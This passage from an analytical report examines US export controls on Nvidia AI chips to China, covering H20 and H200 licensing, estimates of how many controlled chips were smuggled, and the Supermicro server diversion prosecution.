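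The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can read the model once and use it for everyone's next token, but it must do the arithmetic for each person separately. In this simplified example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. A real service also reads each user's conversation from memory, which favours the H20. Training involves far more arithmetic for each read from memory, so the H20 can take more than six times as long as the H100.

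ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference. That is fair for long conversations and small groups of users, but it overstates the H20's performance for a service that can handle hundreds of short requests together.

### How many of each chip China bought

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated lawful sales mostly from data compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute. It converted the sales into H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing power of one H100. The conversion uses 8-bit operations per second, so it undervalues the H20 in the same way TPP does.

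| Chip | Sold without a licence | Estimated number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Including a small number of AMD chips, the total is just over 460,000 H100e. ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000 for that total, but only a single figure for each chip. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide and the Chinese share is a guess. Dividing the $14 billion to $22 billion of H20 sales in the earlier example by $12,000 a chip gives a rough range of 1.2 million to 1.8 million H20s.

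ChinaTalk's conversion for one AMD chip, the MI308X, looks wrong. It counts each chip as two thirds of an H100, which would mean a TPP of about 10,500. AMD could not have sold such a chip to China without a licence. The error hardly affects the total, because it involves only 32,500 chips.

China bought about 13 times as many H20s as H800s but got only about twice the total computing power. The 2023 limits therefore reduced what each chip could contribute to training. They did much less to limit inference, and Nvidia made up for part of the lost computing power by selling more chips.

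### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia told investors that in April 2025 the US government wrote to it requiring a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. BIS did not change the published limits, and the H20 still fell within them.

The government reversed its policy that summer but kept the licence requirement. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that this arrangement might conflict with the US Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and with the export control law, which forbids BIS from charging fees for licences. Beijing then raised security concerns about the H20, and few sales followed.

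President Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. This time the government takes its share through the 25 percent tariff, which is formally a charge on imports.

The BIS rule of January 2026 opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 is far above both limits. The H200's TPP is almost seven times that of the H20, which had needed a licence nine months earlier because it was considered too capable.

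Besides passing the laboratory test in the United States, a shipment has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify that American customers can get enough of it.
- Making chips for China must not take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- The total TPP of a product shipped to China must not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States.
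- The buyer must have security procedures that keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and must not put them to military use.

The third condition is the only firm limit on quantity, and it grows with American sales. To ship 580,000 H200s to China, Nvidia would need to have shipped about 1.16 million to American customers.

### How many H200s BIS licensed and how many arrived

BIS had licensed 579,868 H200s for China by May 2026, but probably only tens of thousands have reached Chinese companies on the mainland through approved imports.

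The licence figure comes from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. They show approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips altogether, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000.

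Deliveries started slowly. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then the main obstacle was Beijing. That month Chinese officials told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should favour Chinese processors for inference. The total could be under 200,000 chips, according to The Information, a technology publication.

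The first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. China was issuing import licences case by case, and most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Many of those chips went to Hong Kong, which does not have the power supply to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*).

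By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) attributes both figures to unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries.

The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with the others. It is larger than the number of H200s that BIS had licensed by May, even without counting any that had gone on to the mainland. It is also far larger than Nvidia's accounts suggest. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost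 at least $15 billion. Kessler had counted very few in July, so sales in earlier quarters can't explain the gap. BIS may have issued more licences after May, or Nvidia may not yet have booked some of the chips as sales. The stockpile may also be smaller than Reuters' sources believed, or include chips that arrived without a licence.

Under US rules, a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse is in China. By that definition, chip deliveries total between about 80,000 and more than 600,000. The relevant number for a developer in Beijing who wants to train a model is still in the tens of thousands.

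The $2.4 billion is $800 million a month, or about 1.4 percent of China's chip imports at May's rate. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before, but Nvidia had reinstated him by 24 November, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*.

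### The approved company with an empty office

*ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish edition of a New York Times investigation by Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), reports that BIS had cleared a Chinese company, New Matrix, to assemble H200s into servers. The chips would therefore pass through New Matrix on the way to someone else. In November several outlets described the approval slightly differently from the original Times account, reporting that the United States had cleared the company, which had a vacant office, to buy H200s.

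The reporters went to New Matrix's listed address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, and found an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company was not in the building's directory, and the park's property managers had no record of it. New Matrix was 17 months old. Chinese corporate records linked its owners to a private equity fund that the US government had blacklisted in 2024, according to *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), reprinted in The Business Times. Later reports named the fund as Wise Road, according to 彭's *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (2026).

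Two analysts who read the records thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with the fund, but no government has confirmed that. A company can register at one address and work at another, so the empty office does not prove that New Matrix is fake or that it diverted any chips.

It suggests that BIS either approved the company without checking its address or knew about the address and accepted some other explanation. Visiting the address and searching company records are among the easiest checks, and journalists did both. These checks matter more for an assembler than for a well-known buyer like Tencent, because BIS has to trust the assembler to pass the chips to the right customer.

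Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so the reviewers may have had little time.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all large buyers in the committee's records, are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr noted that some approved buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared them. Unlike the Entity List, the Pentagon's list does not by itself create a licence requirement. BIS knew who these buyers were, and approving them was a policy choice rather than another failure to check.

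### Whether to sell China weaker chips

Huang has made the best-known case for selling. He said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported. The argument is that Nvidia can spend what it earns in China on developing its next chips. It also holds that developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch, and that every order that goes to Huawei instead gives Huawei money and experience. On this view, selling a chip somewhat worse than the best keeps Chinese companies as customers without letting them catch up.

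Opponents reply that a weaker chip can still do a lot of work, as DeepSeek showed with the H800. The H200 is a bigger concession. If all 579,868 licensed chips went into use, they would add about 580,000 H100e, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all the AI chips China had lawfully bought from abroad since 2020. That would increase the total computing power available to China, which ChinaTalk estimates at 2.8 million H100e, by about a fifth.

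The dependence argument also holds only if Beijing lets Chinese companies become dependent, and its import limits suggest it will not. Officials were willing to admit some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while keeping inference for domestic suppliers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. China had a policy of self-reliance in chips long before the 2022 controls, so removing the controls would probably not end that policy.

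Chinese companies themselves still want Nvidia's products. The asking price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan by the end of October 2026. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a list price of over $35 billion in total. If Nvidia delivers even 25% of that order, it will earn several times what it made from licensed chips in its latest quarter.

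Those orders weaken the financial case for selling the H200, because Nvidia can earn a lot in China from products below the limits. BIS will also have to decide again whether to restrict chips that fall below its limits, as it did with the H800 in 2023 and the H20 in 2025. It will have to consider the number of chips as well as their lower performance, since three million cards is about twice the number of H20s that China bought.

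## Estimating how many controlled chips were smuggled

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought China about as much AI computing power as lawful foreign suppliers had, and possibly much more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) smuggled, compared with just over 460,000 imported lawfully. The 90 percent range for the smuggled total runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so lawful imports could also have been considerably larger.

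Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, one starting with the chips that went missing outside China and the other with the people who sell them inside China. In principle the two estimates should match, because someone has to divert each chip and then someone has to pass it to a user. Both count only chips that physically entered China, and leave out those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

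### Adding up the alleged cases

Epoch AI used indictments and news investigations to collect smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The figures are rounded.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| A dealer known as Mike | 4,800 | 4,800 |
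| A broker known as William | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Six smaller cases | 5,800 | 5,500 |
| **Total given by Epoch AI** | **157,000** | **282,000** |

Two cases make up about 90 percent of the estimated smuggled computing power. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. In the other case, Nvidia could not at first find about 50,000 of the chips that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported. Many of the chips in both cases were B200s, which have about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

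The list may overstate what reached China, because courts have yet to test most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI therefore counted between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also cut the total by about 20 percent to allow for errors in the reporting.

The list also omits any smuggling that nobody has found. To correct for that, Epoch AI divided by a detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that investigators or journalists have uncovered. Its median estimate of this rate was about 25 percent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI used research on other offences, which puts detection at 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a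 repeat offender can trace earlier shipments.

### What the detection rate does to the total

A simplified version of the calculation needs only one value for each input. Count three quarters of the Supermicro chips (106,000 H100e), half of the Megaspeed chips (55,000) and all the others (30,000). That makes 191,000 H100e, or 153,000 after the 20 percent cut. Then:

**Total smuggled = computing power in known cases ÷ detection rate**

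| Detection rate | Starting from all 282,000 H100e | Starting from 153,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The last column is close to Epoch AI's own result for this method, a median of 530,000 with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from the detection rate. (Epoch AI gives the top of its range for the rate as 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a footnote. At 60 percent the simplified total would be 255,000.)

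Dividing by a low detection rate also magnifies uncertainty about any single case. At a detection rate of 25 percent, each H100e on the list adds 3.2 to the total, even after the 20 percent cut. The estimate is therefore about 355,000 H100e higher if Megaspeed diverted all of its missing chips than if it diverted none, a difference larger than the total for all known cases.

The method has another weakness when two cases dominate. An operation that buys billions of dollars of servers should be easier to notice than one that buys a few dozen chips. If investigators have already found the largest operations, they have detected a larger share of the smuggled computing power than of the smugglers, and multiplying the largest cases by four would add several Supermicro-sized operations that never happened. Epoch AI's range includes detection rates well above 25 percent, which allows for this possibility,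 but its median does not assume it.

### Counting the sellers in China

Selling a smuggled chip is legal in China, so dealers can look for customers fairly openly. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 in August. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

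The trade grew after the H20 restriction of April 2025. A Financial Times investigation, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, used contracts and interviews to estimate that dealers sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. One dealer, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of those sales.

Grunewald and Fist (2025) made the first detailed estimate of this market in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single graphics cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every listing had that much stock, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or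 about 98,000 GPUs.

That number is weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled. Few sellers stated their stock, some listings were probably fake, and two dealers may have been advertising the same servers. It also misses large deals, which buyers are more likely to negotiate in private. The listings show that the chips were easy to find. Grunewald and Fist noted reports of delivery within weeks at prices not much higher than in the United States. Epoch AI's cases suggest larger markups. Mike's chips cost $180 million from the manufacturer and sold for $230 million, and another dealer roughly doubled the price.

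Epoch AI estimated the total by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, it used CNAS's ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Such models use the geometric mean as the middle of a range, which here gives about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, or 117,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through these sellers. This raises the total to about 143,000.

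Fewer reports counted the sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened that range to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for sellers as large as Gate of the Era during the months when the H20 was unavailable.

### Running the calculation thousands of times

Multiplying the middle values gives a single estimate but doesn't show how far off it could be. Multiplying all the lowest values gives fewer than 8,000 chips in 2024, and all the highest gives 1.8 million, before any correction for chips that bypass the market. Both totals are unlikely because every input would have to be extreme in the same direction.

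A Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by repeating the calculation with random inputs, using likely values more often than unlikely ones. One run might use 60 sellers, 900 chips each and a market share of 80 percent, which gives 67,500 chips. The next might use 110 sellers, 3,000 chips each and 90 percent, which gives about 367,000. ChinaTalk used 200,000 runs for its own estimate. When the results are sorted from smallest to largest, the median is the one in the middle, and the 90 percent range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent.

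Running the simulation more times makes its result steadier but does not improve its inputs. If the true number of chips per seller lies outside the range the researchers chose, the estimate will still be wrong.

Epoch AI assumed that volumes differ between sellers but that all sellers have better and worse years together. This is a compromise between two simpler methods. Drawing a separate volume for each seller would make the total look too certain, because large and small volumes would cancel out, while using one randomly drawn average for all sellers would let the size of the whole market swing from tiny to huge.

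This method gave a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why combining the two methods changes the answer

Epoch AI's combined median is 660,000, which is higher than 615,000, the simple average of its two separate medians (530,000 and 700,000). It is higher because Epoch AI averaged the individual runs before taking the median, and this outweighed the extra weight it gave to the case list, which has the lower median.

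Suppose, for example, that each method has three equally likely answers: 300,000, 500,000 and 1 million, so each has a median of 500,000. Pairing every answer from one method with every answer from the other gives nine averages, in thousands: 300, 400, 400, 500, 650, 650, 750, 750 and 1,000. Their median is higher, at 650,000, because the high answers are further from the middle than the low ones. A high answer from either method therefore raises the average by more than a low one lowers it.

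Averaging the two methods also narrows the range. Each method alone gives 1 million a third of the time, but the average reaches 1 million only when both do, which happens in one of nine pairs. In Epoch AI's results, the top of the range is about nine times the bottom for the case list and ten times for the seller count, but only five and a half times for the combination.

That narrowing is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but they are partly shared. William, Mike and three other dealers appear in the evidence for both. William sold 2,400 H100s to a company in eastern China through a Malaysian shell company, and a reporter could describe that deal from the seller's side or the buyer's. The $1 billion of sales in 2025 may include some of the Supermicro servers, since Gate of the Era and other dealers sold that brand. Epoch AI says it cannot tell how much the two overlap.

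Averaging may also be the wrong choice if one method is sound and the other is badly wrong, because the truth could then lie near the end of the sound method's range. A more cautious approach would be to pick one method at random for each run. The median would then lie between 530,000 and 700,000, and the range would stay nearly as wide as before.

### How the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates compare

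CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90 percent range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS modeled two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies, buy in bulk from server makers and send some of the chips to China.

ChinaTalk took the 2024 figure from CNAS and ran its own simulation for 2025. Epoch AI converted the estimates to a common unit, except for ChinaTalk's cumulative total below, which uses ChinaTalk's own conversion.

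| Median estimate, H100e | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100 equivalent (H100e), but CNAS had assumed that about a third were A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's computing power. Correcting for that would lower ChinaTalk's total by about 37,000 H100e, to 415,000.

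Most of the difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from 2025. Epoch AI estimated that more chips were smuggled that year (280,000 against 216,000) and assumed that more of them were B200s or similar models. Each of these differences explains about half of the gap.

The three estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI's seller count uses the CNAS ranges, ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS result, and all three depend on the same few newspaper investigations. A mistake in the CNAS range for chips per seller would affect all three. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when it included the newly public Supermicro allegations.

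### What customs data and public records add

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on what dealers say. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

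If the missing $3.2 billion was all AI servers, it would come to roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch AI's case list. A fifth to a quarter of the 660,000 would then have passed through one country.

Differences in how countries record trade could also explain the gap. Customs services usually record an import by where the goods were made and an export by where they are going. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can therefore count as an import from Malaysia in China's figures and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's, whether or not it contains a controlled chip.

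Records that name the chips show far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six months of purchasing records from Chinese universities and research institutes. It also found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, together worth $13.4 million, enough to buy about 500 H100s. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and smugglers have reason to leave them out. Its findings confirm that the trade exists but can't be used to distinguish a market of 50,000 chips from one of 500,000.

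### Objections to the large estimates

The plea deal in the Hao Global case describes 1,776 H100s that US authorities believe reached China, which makes it hard to defend Nvidia's longtime claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But the case is one of the smaller ones on Epoch AI's list and makes up less than 1 percent of it, so it does little to support the larger numbers.

Nvidia also told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition". Large clusters break down often, and Nvidia does not repair smuggled hardware. ChinaTalk agrees that much of the smuggled computing power may be hard to use in large clusters, and says it is unclear how well other engineers can repair the hardware. These problems are a good reason to doubt that 660,000 smuggled H100e are as useful as 660,000 bought lawfully, but they cast little doubt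 on the number of chips smuggled, because dealers found buyers for them at a markup. A company that wants to run a model rather than train one can also do a lot with a single server.

Nvidia's most specific objection concerns Megaspeed. The company says that after visiting more warehouses it identified "substantially" all of the missing chips, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said it had "counted every one". Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that Nvidia hasn't said how many it found. If Nvidia is right, the simplified total at a 25 percent detection rate falls from 610,000 to about 435,000 H100e, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate.

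A sceptic could reasonably object that the models extrapolate from a few news stories to hundreds of thousands of chips. Grunewald and Fist describe their result as a range of possible outcomes, not a count of confirmed cases. Their earlier work shows how unstable such estimates are. In October 2023 they estimated a 50 percent chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later estimate for that year was 11 times higher.

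They reply that detailed evidence would be scarce even if smuggling were widespread, because BIS has few investigators in Asia and very limited freedom to work in China, while sellers have little incentive to find out where their chips end up. Smuggling could therefore be large despite the lack of proof, but this argument isn't evidence that it is. The best support for an estimate in the hundreds of thousands is the case list. Even after the discounts for unproven claims, it contains about 150,000 H100e, and the true total is lower only if the two largest cases prove mostly unfounded and little else has gone undetected.

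### Where China's AI computing power comes from

ChinaTalk put the computing power available to Chinese companies at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100e | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
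| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |

Huawei supplies about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese companies. Those figures rely on the makers' specifications, and ChinaTalk notes that the chips may not perform as well in practice.

The estimate for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk added up known data centres that serve Chinese customers, mostly in Southeast Asia, and scaled up the total to allow for unknown ones. Chinese companies had plenty of chips to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 through 2025 were commercially available. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on rented chips, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems too pessimistic, since the heaviest traffic during training is between chips in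 the same building.

A second ChinaTalk article based its estimate on the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two estimates could easily be this close by chance, because the range is so wide, from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, excluding rented ones.

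### Coverage measured in computing power

Controlled chips make up a far larger share of China's AI computing power than of its spending on chips. In the H20 example, the chips accounted for about 4 percent of the value of chip imports. Smuggled chips alone make up 25 percent of the 1.8 million H100e inside China, based on ChinaTalk's figures. Epoch AI's median estimate would raise that share to 33 percent, with a range of 18 to 54 percent.

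That counts only chips that needed a licence when they entered China. The A100, A800, H800 and H20 were free of the requirement when Nvidia sold most of them, but every one of them needs a licence today. Applying the current rules to all the chips in the count therefore gives a higher figure:

| What counts as controlled | Share of AI computing power inside China |
|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 25% |
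| Smuggled chips and lawful imports | 50% |
| The same, plus all of Huawei's chips | 89% |

The last line is an upper limit. It matters because many of Huawei's "domestic" chips contain silicon dies that TSMC made in Taiwan, and supplying those dies to Huawei required a licence. Grunewald and Fist cite estimates that TSMC made 2 million to 3million of them. That could be enough for most or all of the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count, although SMIC also makes some of them in China.

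These shares exclude the million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. Most of those chips would need a licence to enter China, but through 2025 a foreign company could generally rent them to Chinese customers without one.

Half of the foreign computing power in the count arrived in spite of the controls, so high coverage doesn't mean that they kept chips out. But the controls did make the total much smaller than it might have been. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as one American company, xAI, had at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, it's unlikely that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to significantly narrow the gap with the largest US cloud companies.

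### Evidence from 2026

All three smuggling estimates stop at the end of 2025, but some broader figures are more recent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes customs-based estimates, published in October 2026, that China has about 10 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, counting chips made in China. In November Grunewald wrote that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. By ChinaTalk's numbers, the share is 52 percent.

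The largest new allegation would nearly double Epoch AI's case list. The Information reported in November that a network around Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, had arranged shipments of 240,000 chips, including H100s and H200s, worth at least $7.5 billion. Some of the chips stayed in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies rented them. The report did not establish how many physically reached China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026). Some may also be chips that Epoch AI already counted under Megaspeed. Epoch AI based its Megaspeed figure on $4.6 billion of imports, but the company's known deals have since grown to $13.3 billion, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (2026).

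Epoch AI's total already includes an allowance for smuggling that was still undiscovered in April 2026. Discovering a case from those years moves part of the total from unknown to known, so the detection rate should rise too. The estimate should rise only if the new case is larger than the model predicted. Adding 240,000 H100e to the list and dividing by the same detection rate would wrongly raise the estimate by almost 800,000 H100e.

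Lawful and domestic supply have grown too. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) describes orders for more than 3 million graphics cards, which could add much more. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. At about 2.5 H100e per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e.

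Epoch AI expected that looser export rules and the break-up of several smuggling operations might reduce the trade. But WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found in November 2026 that Chinese companies were still advertising restricted chips on their websites and in catalogues. The steep rise in asking prices for H200 servers could mean that smugglers are bringing in fewer chips or that demand has grown faster than they can meet it.

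## Prosecuting from the United States: the Supermicro servers

US prosecutors have charged four people over Supermicro servers that allegedly went to China without a licence. By 8 December 2026, one had pleaded guilty, one was awaiting trial in New York and two were fugitives. The case accounts for half of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, so the list's total depends heavily on which parts of the case are established.

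### What prosecutors allege

The first indictment, filed on 17 March 2026 and unsealed two days later, named three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro and was a board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call only "Company-1", to order the servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repackage them and send them to China. False records presented Company-1 as the final user.

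Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. In March prosecutors said that at least $510 million of them, about a fifth, reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 chips for the full $2.5 billion implies a price of about $250,000 per eight-chip server, so $510 million would be roughly 2,000 servers.

Later accounts often give the larger sum as the amount diverted. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) describes the December indictment as alleging a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion of servers. That goes further than the March announcement, which gave $2.5 billion as the value of Company-1's purchases. But prosecutors can prove a conspiracy charge without showing that every server arrived, because the charge concerns what people agreed to do.

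The December indictment added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. The indictment covers diversion on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao financed the purchases and coordinated the shipments. After Supermicro put Megaspeed on a compliance hold in late February 2025, Liaw allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer, which would mean that Company-1 is not Megaspeed.

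### Where each defendant's case stands

| Defendant | Citizenship | Charged | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw | United States | March 2026 | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Sun | Taiwan | March 2026 | Pleaded guilty on 8 October, awaiting sentence |
| Chang | Taiwan | March 2026 | Fugitive |
| Shao | China | December 2026 | Fugitive, reportedly in China |

In July, Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026) gave 2 November as the date of Liaw's trial, but on 8 December The Straits Times still described him as awaiting trial.

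Reports also differ on what Sun admitted. Inquisitr mentions only a conspiracy to violate export control laws. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, lists four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. This list is more authoritative because the report is based on a court filing. The March indictment had only the first three counts, so prosecutors must have added obstruction later.

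Sun's plea makes him the only defendant whose guilt is settled. No jury has heard the evidence, and the court cannot treat his plea as proof against Liaw, though Sun could testify. According to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), he pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors, and his sentencing is scheduled for September 2027. Courts often delay a sentence that long when a defendant is cooperating, but the date alone doesn't show that Sun is. His guilty plea to conspiracy also doesn't establish how many servers reached China.

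Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process, and says an outside investigation found no sales of controlled products to known restricted parties. Ehsan (2026) points out in *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees* that this defence does not explain how servers could have left through an intermediary. The finding about restricted parties doesn't help the company much, because the alleged scheme relied on a buyer that looked acceptable.

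### The substitute servers

Prosecutors allege that the group showed inspectors thousands of non-working replicas after the real servers had gone to China. The group allegedly showed them first to Supermicro's own compliance staff, during an audit of a Company-1 warehouse in August 2025. It allegedly reused some of them in December, when the Commerce Department inspected the purchases. Prosecutors also accuse Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during that visit.

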